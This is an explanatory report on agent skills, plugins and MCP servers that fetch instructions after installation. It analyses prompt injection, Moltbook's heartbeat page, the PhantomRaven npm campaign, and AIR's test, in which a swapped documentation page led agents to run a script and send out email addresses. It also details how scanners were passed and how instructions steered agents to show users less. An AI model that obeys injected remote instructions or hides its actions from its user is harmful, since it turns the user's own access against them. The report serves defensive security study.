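# Agent packages that fetch instructions after installation: how a harmless install can turn malicious later, and what prevents it

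## What is an agent package, and what does installing one permit?

An agent package is an add-on for an AI agent. It can be a folder of written instructions, a bundle of such folders with extra commands, or a program that supplies new tools. People install packages so that an agent can fill in PDF forms, query a company database or follow a team's procedure for releasing software. Much of a package is plain English that a language model reads and follows, and it can include instructions to fetch more text while the agent works. Whoever controls that text has a delayed control channel, which is a way to direct the agent after its user has approved the package.

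### Agents, context windows and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command shell, a file system and a web browser, on a user's behalf. The model only produces text. When the text contains a request to run a command or open a file, a program called the harness carries it out and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both work this way on a developer's own computer.

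The context window is the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at a given step. It holds the standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the files that the agent has opened and the output of the tools it has used. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Markers in the sequence show where a user's message begins or a tool's output ends, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. This training can fail, and nothing in the way the model works stops it from treating a sentence in a web page as an order.

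*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this weakness to a similar one that databases once had. A parameterised database query sends the command and the user's values through separate channels, so a value can never become part of the command. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, an agent that opens a page to look up a price may find an instruction to send a file somewhere, and it may comply. Whether it does depends on the model and the harness, and the paper notes that reported behaviour differs between models under identical attacks.

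Agent packages make it harder to protect an agent from hostile instructions in files. A rule such as "ignore any instruction found in a file" would stop the agent from following a hostile document, but it would also disable every skill, because a skill is a file of instructions.

### Skills and staged loading

A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions, named SKILL.md, and optional scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues count several dozen products that have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. SKILL.md opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description. The rest is ordinary prose, so writing a skill takes no programming.

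Agents load skills in stages because keeping the full text of a hundred skills in context would waste most of the context window. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills*, the name and description of every installed skill enter the system prompt at startup, using about 100 tokens per skill. The agent reads the body of SKILL.md, which should be under 5,000 tokens, with a shell command only when a request matches the skill's description. It reads supplementary files only if the body refers to them and the task needs them. The agent runs scripts without loading their code into the context window and receives only their output.

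Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates the sequence with a PDF skill. The agent sees the description at startup, reads the main instructions when a user provides a PDF, and opens a separate file on forms only if there is a form to fill in. A bundled Python script extracts the form's fields without loading the script or the PDF into the model's context.

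This arrangement saves a lot of space, but it also means that the description influences the model in every session, even when nobody uses the skill. The body takes effect as it exists on disk when the skill is used, so it may differ from the text the user saw at installation. Li and colleagues point out that the user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content. If a bundled script does something that the instructions don't mention, the model can judge it only by the script's output.

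### Plugins and MCP servers

A plugin is a bundle that can hold skills, commands, hooks (actions that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session) and settings for tool servers. Users generally install plugins from a code repository. A plugin's skills load in the same stages as any other skills.

An MCP server is a program, local or remote, that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024 to reduce the number of integrations developers had to build. Linking M applications to N services could take up to M × N integrations, but with a common protocol each application and service only has to support that protocol. When an agent connects, it requests the server's tool definitions. Each definition contains a tool's name, description and parameters, which the model reads to decide how to use the tool. A weather server,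 for example, might offer a tool with a one-line description and a single parameter for the city. The definitions usually enter the model's context window before it uses any of the tools, though some harnesses hold them back until the agent searches for a suitable tool. Whatever a tool returns also enters the context window.

Li and colleagues credit MCP with a partial boundary between instructions and data, since the model fills in named parameters instead of following free prose. The boundary is only partial because whoever runs the server still writes each tool's description in free prose.

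OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, which ran from 2023 to 2024, were much stricter than either format. Their code ran on the provider's servers, a manifest listed every permitted operation, and each plugin had to be reviewed before it entered the store. The plugins were also laborious to write, and few people used them. The later formats became more flexible and more widely used partly because they dropped those constraints.

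### Whose permissions a package uses

On a personal computer, a package's scripts run with the permissions of the person who installed it. Anthropic describes plugins and marketplaces as highly trusted components that can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges. A local MCP server also runs with the user's permissions. A remote one runs on its operator's machine and can access only what the agent sends it and the accounts the user has connected to it.

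OpenClaw is an agent that can also handle a user's messages. According to the security company Snyk, a newly installed skill inherits OpenClaw's access to the shell, the file system, credentials in environment variables and configuration files, and memory that lasts across sessions, as well as its ability to send email, Slack and WhatsApp messages.

An installed skill inherits the agent's privileges and creates no new ones. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates privilege from authority. The agent could already run a shell and read the user's files. The skill gains the authority to direct the agent in using them, and keeps it in later sessions. To estimate how much of this access skills use, the team examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and ClawHub. Half contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands, 35% that it could read files,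 31% that it could send data over the network and 13% that it could access credentials. A language model inferred these capabilities from the files using a scoring rubric that the team has not published, and the sample leaves out both the most popular skills and the unused ones. The team also ran nearly all of the skills in a sandbox and saw about one in twelve use a shell. A single run exercises only a few of a skill's possible paths, so the true share that use a shell is probably between one in twelve and half.

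A skill's header can include a field called `allowed-tools`. In at least one major agent, Pandey and colleagues report, this field removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it names and leaves every other tool available, so it loosens permissions rather than restricting them. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header had anything in the field, and 59% of those entries understated what the skill's files could do. Support for the field also varies by harness. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code uses it, but Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it.

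A skill's network access depends on the product that runs it. According to Anthropic, a skill that runs through the Claude API sits in a container with no network access, while the same skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the computer. On claude.ai, access depends on user and administrator settings. A package whose scripts download instructions from the web is therefore a risk in Claude Code, but the scripts can't download those instructions when the skill runs through the API.

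### One installation, from listing to first run

A developer who uses Claude Code might find a plugin in a marketplace run by another company. The plugin contains a form-filling skill and an MCP server for document storage.

A plugin can be listed in a marketplace without anyone having reviewed it. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, anyone can host a marketplace with a repository or web address and a catalogue file in the right format. Anthropic chooses the plugins in its own official marketplace, and its community marketplace admits only plugins that have passed automated validation and safety screening. Even so, Anthropic warns users that it cannot verify that plugins work as intended.

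The large skill sites differ in their security checks. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no mandatory security review at SkillsMP or skills.rest in December 2025. Pandey and colleagues report that SkillsMP's documentation has since described an automated scan at installation, and that ClawHub's documentation describes no compulsory review before publication, but they tested neither claim. When Snyk examined ClawHub, publishing a skill there required a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

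The developer now adds the marketplace and asks for the plugin. Inside a session, Claude Code can do both with one command, and it shows the developer only the marketplace's address and waits for confirmation. The equivalent command in an ordinary shell adds the marketplace without asking.

The best opportunity for a human check comes next, when the session command opens a details pane with the plugin's description and, in many cases, a list of the skills, hooks and servers it will install. For a local or custom marketplace, the pane can instead show a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation, according to Anthropic's plugin instructions. Even when the list appears, it doesn't show what the components contain. A careful developer would open the repository and read every file, as Anthropic advises for skills from less trusted sources, but the process doesn't require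 it.

The developer chooses whether the plugin applies to one project or all of them, and Claude Code downloads it along with any plugins it depends on. The success message lists those dependencies only after they are on the machine. Once the plugin is enabled, the MCP server starts automatically and adds its tools to those the agent already has. The skill's description goes into the system prompt, and nobody looks at any of this text as it reaches the model.

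Later, the developer asks the agent to complete a form. The model matches the request to the description, reads SKILL.md and runs the bundled script. Claude Code may ask for permission before it runs the command, which gives a person another chance to review the command. No one reviews the code inside the script again, and the model never sees it. If SKILL.md also tells the agent to check a web page for the latest instructions, the agent opens the page and its text enters the context window. Earlier checks did not cover that text because it was not part of the package.

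Updates can also change a plugin after installation. Plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces update automatically by default, and the user sees a notice with the plugin's name. Plugins from third-party marketplaces stay the same until the user updates them or turns on automatic updates. Our developer's copy therefore will not change unprompted, but the content its server and web page return still can.

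A skill on its own can skip nearly all of these steps. The user installs it by copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills, and approves nothing beyond the copy. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can turn on a scanner for skills that staff upload to claude.ai or to Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. Anthropic says the scanner does not cover skills uploaded through its API or developer console.

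### How the marketplaces grew

The number of files listed on SkillsMP, a site that indexes SKILL.md files from public repositories, grew more than 260-fold in eleven months. Liu and colleagues found 15,082 skills there in December 2025, and 27,365 on skills.rest. By November 2026 SkillsMP listed more than 4 million files, according to *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Skill-Composer* also reports over 85,000 skills on ClawHub.

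Growth in the number of skills seems to have been fastest in spring 2026. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of how much skills help agents, includes a timeline of when skills appeared. The number of new skills per day first reached a hundred on 16 October 2025 and peaked at 33,692 on 7 April 2026.

None of these totals measures how many skills people use. The platform itself reported the November figure, and an index of public files includes abandoned experiments and copies. PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of such packages, gathered about 1.95 million skills from six marketplaces for its 2026 analysis, *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs*. About 46% were duplicates, which left 1,046,565 distinct skills. Early counts also disagree. For January 2026, *SkillsBench* reports 37,000 skills across all its sources and the security company ESET (2026) reports about 60,000 in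 public circulation, yet a crawl that Pandey and colleagues cite found 73,193 on SkillsMP alone. The number of skills has clearly grown, but these counts are too unreliable to show exactly how much.

When a marketplace removes an unsafe skill, copies can remain in other repositories and on the machines of everyone who installed it.

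## How does a harmless-looking install become a control channel?

Suppose the developer's form-filling skill has the agent read a web page before each form. At installation, the page might contain only the current version number of the form. A month later, it might also contain an instruction to email every completed form to a stranger. The skill's files have not changed, so there is no new version to review and no update notice.

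The page is a delayed control channel because the agent fetches it at runtime, after the user's approval. "Delayed control channel" is not a standard term. Snyk's scanner, whose results appear on the skill directory skills.sh, gives a similar but broader warning, "runtime URL that controls agent". In skills.sh's *fetch* (2026), that warning applies to a skill that retrieves any address the user supplies. The page at that address could contain a prompt injection, but the user picks the address each time, so no particular outsider gains lasting control.

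### What a review can cover

For a given model, harness and user request, the agent's behaviour at time *t* is

*b*(*t*) = *f*(*p*, *c*(*t*))

The agent's behavior at time *t* is *f*(*p*, *c*(*t*)), where *p* is the installed package, *c*(*t*) is the content fetched at time *t*, and *f* is everything the model and harness do with the two. A reviewer at time 0 can read *p* and, by opening every link, *c*(0). The reviewer can therefore establish at most that *f*(*p*, *c*(0)) is acceptable. That result holds later only if *c*(*t*) still equals *c*(0), or if the agent behaves safely whatever the content is. A defender can freeze the content or limit what the agent will do with it.

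Even the instructions fetched during review, *c*(0), can mislead a reviewer, because the server can send different text to users. If the package updates itself, *p* also changes over time, and the review covers only the version the reviewer saw, *p*(0).

Marketplaces and developers know about the problem. In its notes on one skill, ClawHub warns that "the installed behavior can change when the remote site changes", even if the reviewed package stays the same. Anthropic warns more generally in its documentation that skills that fetch data from external URLs are particularly risky because the content may contain malicious instructions, and that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when its external dependencies change.

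Reading every bundled file doesn't show a reviewer the instructions a package will fetch later. In its engineering post on skills, Anthropic also advises reviewers to look for instructions that connect Claude to untrusted network sources. This check will find the link, but the reviewer can only guess who will control the linked page later.

### Four conditions

An outsider can use a delayed control channel to cause harm only if all of these conditions hold:

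1. The content can change without the package changing.
2. Someone outside the user's trust controls the content.
3. The agent treats the content as instructions. For fetched code, the equivalent is that the agent runs it.
4. The agent has the power to act on those instructions.

A defence that reliably removes any one of these conditions prevents the attack. If a skill links to one exact revision of a file, nobody can change the text without changing the link. Outsiders can't control a page on a company's internal network unless they break in. A script that reads a single exchange rate from a website and discards the rest gives the site's owner no way to issue orders, though a false rate could still cause damage. If an agent can only draft text for a person to read, hostile instructions can do much less.

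Control is the hardest condition to assess in advance. A reviewer can see at installation that a link is changeable and that the agent has shell access, but can't predict whether the page's owner will later sell the site, lose the password or turn dishonest. Any of these can put an outsider in control with no visible change on the user's computer.

An agent's power comes mostly from permissions it already has. Pandey and colleagues describe an agent that a skill turns against its user as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that another party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration from December 2025 in which security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware. After a single approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

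### Who can change the content, and when

A skill can tell an agent to fetch online documentation and follow it. The *Web Interface Guidelines* skill on skills.sh does this for a legitimate purpose, checking website code against design rules kept by the web-hosting company Vercel. Its SKILL.md sets out the procedure, but the rules are in a GitHub repository, and the agent downloads the current version from the main branch before each review. Anyone with permission to change that branch can change the rules used in the next review. A security test that reportedly reached 26,000 agents also relied on content outside the installed package.

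A remote configuration file can change what an agent does even if it holds settings, such as version numbers or server addresses, rather than instructions. The skill in skills.sh's *claude* (2026) has the agent fetch a list of versions from a public GitHub repository and compare it with local information to decide whether to suggest an update. Snyk's audit rated this a medium risk because public content can change the agent's next actions. The repository's owner can edit the file at any time, and the agent receives the edit at its next check.

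How much the owner can do with a configuration file depends on how the agent reads it. If a script extracts only a version number, the owner can do little more than trigger an update prompt. But when the model reads the whole file, any sentence the owner adds enters the context window.

When an agent polls a page every few hours, the page's operator doesn't have to wait for the user to request a related task. An edit can reach all active copies within one interval.

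Unpinned dependencies let an outsider change code as well as text. A dependency is a software library that a script needs, and it is unpinned if the script doesn't fix its version. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, published by the package-scanner maker SafeDep, describes a Python script that lists its libraries in a comment at the top. When the agent runs the script, the tool uv reads the list, creates a temporary environment and downloads the latest versions. The library's publisher can release a malicious version after the skill's review, and a later run will execute it. SafeDep contrasts this with a traditional supply-chain attack, in which the malicious code has to exist when the user installs the package.

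Mature software ecosystems reduce this risk with lock files, which record the exact version of every library. Skill authors publish to the registry without lock files or the automated checks that keep out versions with known flaws, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* describes a cruder method, in which a skill downloads a script and runs it in one step, so nobody can inspect it first.

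With automatic updates, the publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account or code repository, can replace any file in the package. The new files arrive at the next update and remain on disk, so a user who kept the old version can compare the two. This comparison isn't possible with a web page that nobody saved. The operator of an MCP server can similarly change its tool definitions after approval.

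The owner of a linked address can also lose control of it. If a domain's owner stops renewing it, someone else can register the name and put new content at the same address. The same can happen with an abandoned account on a code-hosting site if someone else can claim its name. The package's author may have done nothing wrong and may have stopped maintaining the package years earlier. SafeDep lists abandoned repositories and stolen accounts as ways to hijack a popular skill, and one form of takeover is called SkillJacking. After a takeover, the new owner can change whatever the link supplies.

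### Moltbook's heartbeat

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Its skill uses a scheduled fetch for an ordinary purpose. To join, a person sends their agent, often OpenClaw, a link to the skill file, and the agent follows its installation instructions.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Moltbook's installation instructions in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The agent saves four files to its skills folder, registers an account and adds an entry to its list of periodic tasks, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat. If at least four hours have passed since the last check, the agent fetches Moltbook's heartbeat page and follows the instructions there. Willison wrote that users had better hope the site's owner never "rug pulls or has their site compromised". Moltbook claimed 32,912 agents on its home page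 at the time.

According to the full instructions on ClawHub's *Moltbook* page, the heartbeat is there because an agent might otherwise register and then forget to take part, and a community needs participation. The tasks on the heartbeat page were mundane. According to the summary in Glama's *Moltbook*, the agent checks its messages and feed, considers posting if a day has passed, and upvotes or comments on other posts. It contacts its owner only when needed, for example about a request for a private conversation.

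The page can change at any time, the agent has instructions to follow it, and OpenClaw can have wide access to the user's computer and accounts. Users therefore depend on the site's operator to stay honest and keep intruders out. ClawHub marked the skill as suspicious for this reason, although it said the skill was plausibly a normal social-network client. It suggested that cautious users ask the publisher for a static, versioned package.

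Other copies of the skill give the website more control. In ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, the agent checks every 30 minutes. skills.sh's *moltbook* (2026) has the agent periodically check for new versions of SKILL.md and HEARTBEAT.md and save them over the local files. The fetched content then becomes part of the package, so the agent still has the last instructions it downloaded if the user later blocks the website.

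Control of the page changed hands within weeks. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta was acquiring Moltbook in March 2026. Neowin's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the social media platform for AI agents* reports that the deal was due to close before the end of that month, and describes a catastrophic security failure in the site's backend shortly after launch.

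Neither event shows that anyone attacked users through the heartbeat page. A backend failure doesn't necessarily let an intruder edit that page, and a company sale is ordinary business. But users who installed the skill in January had agreed to follow a page run by Moltbook's founders, and the sale gave control of that page to a company those users had not chosen.

### Why honest authors use live content

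Live content saves authors from publishing a new version every time a fact changes. Vercel's skill fetches its rules before each review to keep them current, and Moltbook invites agents to fetch its files again to see new features. An author can edit one page to correct a mistake for every user, including those who never install updates.

Teams also have a practical reason to keep instructions in one place. Custom skills don't sync between claude.ai, Anthropic's API and Claude Code. On claude.ai, each team member has to upload a separate copy, and administrators can't manage the copies centrally. A team whose procedures change every week can avoid repeated uploads by putting the procedures on an internal page and linking the skill to it. This is much safer than linking to a stranger's website because the team controls the page.

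Banning every runtime fetch would break useful packages. Many could ship their content in new versions instead, but users would get corrections more slowly and would have to install each update.

### Staged malware, swapped files and PhantomRaven

Malware authors have long split their programs into stages. A small first program contacts a server and downloads the harmful part. The file a scanner examines may contain little that is obviously malicious, and the attacker can change the harmful part later.

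The underlying flaw is the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, a program may check that a file is safe, then open it after another program has swapped the file. This gap can last a fraction of a second in an operating system, but with an agent package it can last from the review for as long as anyone uses the package.

Koi Security, which sells package monitoring, found a closer precedent in October 2025, a campaign it named PhantomRaven on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The visible code in a PhantomRaven package could be as simple as a script that printed a greeting. The package also listed a dependency by web address, which npm permits but few developers use. During installation, npm fetched that dependency from the attacker's server and ran a script inside it without prompting the developer. The script collected email addresses, npm and GitHub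 credentials, and other secrets from the developer's machine. The npm website showed zero dependencies for the package because it did not follow the external address.

Koi counted 126 packages and more than 86,000 downloads since August 2025. One developer or automated system can download a package many times, so the download count is not a count of victims. Koi also raised the possibility that the server could send harmless code to researchers and malicious code to companies, or wait several weeks before switching to malicious code. The campaign continued after Koi's report. Endor Labs, another security company, found 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026, and 81 were still available when it published its findings.

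PhantomRaven fetched its code during installation, so a developer would not fetch it again until the next install. A skill can trigger a new fetch every time it is used, because the agent rereads SKILL.md each time and can follow an instruction in it to fetch a page.

### What changes when the payload is plain language

An attacker can use a delayed control channel to direct an agent without sending it any code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats malicious prompts as a form of malware and calls this stage of an attack command and control, the usual term for an attacker's continuing contact with a compromised machine. The attacker needs a lasting foothold in the application and a way for the application to fetch their instructions from the internet. With both, the attacker can change the agent's objective each time the model runs. A malicious skill can provide both, and the user installs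 it voluntarily.

An attacker who uses plain-language instructions also needs to know less about the target. Malicious code has to work with the computer's operating system, file locations and installed software, whereas a written instruction can state a goal and leave the agent to find the relevant files and choose the commands. The same instruction might work on a Mac and a Linux server, although the agent would take different steps on each.

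Security software has less to examine because the attacker may never send an executable file. The fetched page can look like ordinary documentation with one added instruction, which the agent can carry out using tools the user installed for legitimate work. A person may recognise a malicious instruction in English more easily than disguised code, but only if they read the page while the instruction is there.

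Instructions are also less reliable for the attacker than code, because a model may ignore or refuse them, while a computer will generally execute any valid program. Willison wrote in January 2026 that the latest models had become better at resisting hostile instructions but were "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". The same model can respond differently to the same text, so a refusal in one test doesn't show that the agent will refuse next time. An attacker who still controls the page can also reword the instruction before the next fetch.

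## What did the test that reportedly reached 26,000 agents show?

The security company AIR reported that its test skill had reached about 26,000 agents, and that AIR had then changed what those agents did without editing the skill. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo described the test in AIR's report *The Story of Skills*, dated 22 June 2026. Public records support much of their account of how the test worked, but the number of agents comes only from AIR.

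### How AIR ran the test

AIR built a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to interview users about their brand and then produce a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR said the experiment took less than an hour to prepare. The developer Johannes Hoppe later examined the experiment for Agentic.Schule, which sells AI development training. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) calls the skill competently written, with clear phases and separate reference files.

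To give the skill a reputation, AIR then opened a pull request, a proposal to change someone else's code repository, to add it to a public collection on GitHub. According to The Hacker News, the collection held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which are bookmarks that many developers read as a sign of quality. The pull request was accepted after a few days. Stars apply to a whole repository, so the new skill appeared with the same 36,000 stars as the others.

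AIR also tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and with those that skills.sh uses, and all of them marked it safe. At that stage, the skill's documentation link used an address that AIR controlled but led to Google's genuine Stitch documentation, so a reviewer who clicked it would have found nothing wrong.

AIR brought in the users through an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were probably less likely than developers to inspect what an agent was installing. However, the skill's text, as reproduced on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), assumes a user who understands programming interfaces and environment variables.

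Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

### Why the instructions looked normal

The skill contained no malicious code. Before the interview could begin, the agent had to set up Stitch's software development kit (SDK), a library that lets other programs use Stitch. Hoppe reviews the setup steps and concludes that an honest author could have used them all unchanged.

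The agent first reads the SDK's documentation and follows it over the model's training data. This makes sense for a new SDK, because the training data may describe an older version or none at all. The skill can't generate a page without the SDK, so the agent installs it if it's missing. It installs it for the whole machine unless the user is clearly working inside a project.

The agent also handles the technical details itself so that the user can get to the interview quickly, since someone who wants a landing page rarely wants to sort out an installation first. Finally, as any careful developer might require, the agent must never display the user's API key, the secret code that gives access to their Stitch account.

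An automated quality review also found no problem with this approach. Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, a page in a directory of skills, gives the skill full marks for how directly an agent can act on its instructions. The review accepts the reason given in the skill for leaving technical details to the outside documentation.

The steps become dangerous in combination because they let an outside page determine what to install, permit the agent to install it and discourage the agent from involving the user. Hoppe notes that the rule about the key also gives the agent a reason to show less of its output. Another instruction has the agent recover from errors without fuss, which could hide signs of trouble from the user.

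The only false detail was the documentation's address, which was in a list of references at the end of the file. The link went to a domain that contained Stitch's name but belonged to AIR. The setup steps came near the start, so someone reading from top to bottom would learn that the agent should trust the documentation long before seeing its address.

A harness that requires permission before each command might still have given the user a chance to stop the script. But the request would have come while setting up a tool that does need to be installed, so a marketer would have had little reason to refuse.

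### How the four conditions applied

AIR's test met all four conditions for a harmful delayed control channel. AIR could rewrite the page without changing the skill's file. An outsider also controlled the content. Users had reason to think the documentation came from Google, but AIR owned the domain and could publish anything there.

The agents also treated the page as instructions. They had less reason to doubt it than a command on an unrelated web page, because an installed skill had sent them there to find out how to set up the SDK, and the page contained what looked like setup steps. The agents could carry out those steps because they were able to download a file, run it and send data over the network.

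The evidence is stronger for the first two conditions than for the others. Anyone can read the link and the setup steps in the public file and check that Google's own Stitch site has a different address. The evidence that agents obeyed the new page and ran its script is AIR's report that email addresses arrived.

If the link had gone to Google's own site, AIR would have had no page to rewrite.

### What outsiders could check

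Hoppe worked from AIR's report and the public record on GitHub, including the pull request, its review and the skill file. He marks which claims come from AIR alone and which he could verify. The skill file is the most important evidence because it shows that the skill relied on an outside page for its installation instructions.

Published audits partly support the claim about clean scanner results. Gen Agent Trust Hub, one of the scanners on skills.sh, rated a copy of the skill safe on 23 April (*brand-landingpage*, 2026). The audit listed the outside address, described it as the vendor's own domain and called the installation a standard procedure. On 2 May, the day skills.sh first recorded the skill in the large repository, the scanner rated it safe again. That audit noted the instruction to install the SDK and warned about prompt injection, but only as a risk from the user's answers to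 the interview. Tessl's page shows that Snyk's scanner passed the skill with no findings. In each case, the skill's files did not include the page that AIR would later replace.

Another marketplace, ClawHub, rated a nearly identical skill less favourably. Its *Brand Frontend* (2026) page labelled the skill "suspicious" on 19 April, with medium confidence. ClawHub objected that the agent might install an SDK from a source the listing did not specify, and that the skill needed an API key the listing did not mention. It advised users to verify the SDK's source first, which could have exposed the false address. In another copy of the ClawHub skill, Implexa's *brand-landingpage*, the file gives the skill's name as brand-landingpage.

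ClawHub's verdict doesn't contradict AIR, which claimed a clean result only from the scanners it had tested. It's also unclear whether AIR published the ClawHub version. But headlines saying the skill passed "every" scanner are overstated, because ClawHub's automated review flagged the installation step as a risk before the large repository had accepted the skill.

### How reliable are AIR's figures?

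The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* both repeat AIR's figures but caution that three of its claims lack independent confirmation: that the test reached 26,000 agents, that corporate accounts were among them, and that AIR could have taken full control of every agent.

A public install count is a rough check on the first claim. Claude Code Plugin Marketplace's *Brand Landingpage* showed 25,400 installs. The count is undated, but the same listing shows 36,200 stars for the repository, close to the number in press reports of the test, so the count probably comes from around the same time. It makes it plausible that the skill spread widely, but it doesn't show how many agents followed the replaced page. Some people install a skill and never use it, and others may have used it only before the swap. Some agents may have refused to run the script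 or lacked the network access to download it.

The two numbers are surprisingly close. If AIR counted only agents that sent back an email address, then almost every recorded installation must have led to an agent running the script, unless many people installed the skill in ways the marketplace did not count or some users triggered several reports each. The 26,000 may also be closer to a count of installations than of agents that ran the script. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because only AIR received the email reports.

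The claim about corporate accounts is easier to believe, because AIR could presumably recognise many work addresses from the company name after the @ sign. Such an address suggests that an employee ran the skill, but it doesn't show what that employee's agent could access or whether the employer had approved the agent.

Full control of every agent is the least certain of the three claims. Any agent that ran AIR's email script ran an outsider's code, which is serious, and the script showed that AIR could get a message out. What else a hostile script could have done depends on the permissions each user had given their agent.

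AIR also had a commercial reason to publicise a large number. According to The Hacker News, AIR's report ends by promoting a managed skill marketplace that the company was launching. On 1 September AIR (2026) announced $50 million in funding, led by Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks, along with a product it calls a firewall for agents. The product finds the skills, plugins and MCP servers that an organisation's agents use and lets security staff revoke the ones they don't want. It also checks packages for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and supply-chain risks, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). AIR also sells access to add-ons it has vetted, and in the funding announcement it presents its security research as evidence that companies need these products.

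A commercial interest doesn't make the count of 26,000 false, but defenders can take the test seriously without accepting that figure, because a few hundred email addresses would have demonstrated the same mechanism.

### Was it only social engineering?

A sceptic could say that AIR simply tricked people. It gave the repository a skill with a misleading link, used an advertisement to attract users unlikely to check it, and set up a website that looked as if it belonged to Google. None of these steps exploited a software bug, and The Hacker News agrees that the test did not really expose a new one. The technique wasn't new either. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got past several skill scanners, including Cisco's and those on skills.sh, and Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that depend on outside content.

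The sceptic is right about the lack of novelty, and the false address does limit what the test shows. A reviewer could have searched for the official Stitch site and compared the two addresses, much as ClawHub's review advised. Hoppe is therefore too pessimistic in writing that anyone who doesn't know Google's address for Stitch by heart has no chance of noticing the substitution. The test doesn't show that a careful person would have missed the problem.

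The test also doesn't show which part of the deception mattered most. skills.sh (2026) lists the same skill under a small account with 2 stars and 64 installs, compared with tens of thousands of installs for the copy in the popular repository. The gap suggests that the repository's reputation helped, but the advertisement could account for much of it. AIR would have needed to advertise both versions to separate the two effects.

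AIR used the false address only to get control of a page that agents would follow. Someone who broke into a genuine documentation site could also change its instructions, and a reviewer who compared addresses would see a match. AIR's test is evidence about that case too, because the agents that ran the script were following a page that their skill had instructed them to trust.

Unlike a phishing email, which has to fool its reader when they click the link, AIR's skill required no further mistake from users after the page changed. They had already installed it while the link still led to genuine documentation. Vendors also have no single bug to patch, since the agent, the repository and the link all worked as intended.

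### The skill is still available

On 23 September, three months after AIR's report, Hoppe found the skill file still in the repository, with its links to AIR's domain intact. Tessl and skills.sh also list the skill, and skills.sh shows more than 27,000 installs.

Someone who finds the skill today could therefore see the same high star count and clean scan that attracted its first users. During setup, their agent would read whatever AIR now publishes at the address. If AIR lets the domain lapse, whoever registers it next will control that page.

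## How can a tool server change after the user has approved it?

The operator of an MCP server can rewrite a tool's description after the user has approved the server. The agent's software regularly fetches the server's list of tools, so the new description reaches the model the same way the old one did. The operator therefore doesn't need a link like the one AIR put in its skill to bring agents back to a page AIR controlled.

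### How a client gets its tool definitions

The client is the part of the harness that connects to MCP servers. It gets a server's tool definitions by sending a `tools/list` request. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the values the model has filled in. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes this exchange in the latest revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026.

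A server's list of tools can change at any time. Under the July revision, each list comes with a freshness hint, the number of milliseconds the client can reuse its copy before asking again. The specification's example uses five minutes, but the server's operator chooses the number. The list can't vary between connections, but it can vary with the user's credentials, so that people see only the tools they're allowed to use. A reviewer and a customer with different accounts can therefore receive different tool definitions without anyone breaking the rules.

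A server can also announce a change with a notification called `list_changed`. In the November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the server sent the notification and the client then requested the tool list again. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) now requires clients to opt in by opening a long-lived stream and specifying which kinds of change to receive notifications about. The server must not send any others. The notification doesn't contain the new definitions or identify which tool changed.

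The `list_changed` notification helps keep clients and servers in sync, but it is a poor security warning because it has to come from the operator the user is worried about. The specification says only that servers "should" send it. A dishonest operator can skip the notification and wait for the client's next routine request. Even when the notification arrives, the client can load the new text without telling the user.

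Not all clients act on the notification either. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, users report that the coding tool ignores it during a session. This inconveniences honest developers whose servers reveal tools only as they become relevant. Although not designed as a defence, ignoring the notification may also delay a hostile description until the client next requests the list.

### What the specification requires of clients

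A user may approve a server once, when adding it, and may then approve individual tool calls. The specification leaves the design of both steps to the client. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, that applications make clear which tools the model can use, and that clients show a tool's inputs before sending them. Each recommendation is worded as a "should", so developers can depart from it. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, suggested treating each "should" as a "must", the term for a binding requirement.

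The specification's July 2026 rules for tools don't require a client to compare a changed definition with the approved one, show the user the difference or ask for approval again. A client can load a rewritten description without telling the user and still follow the specification.

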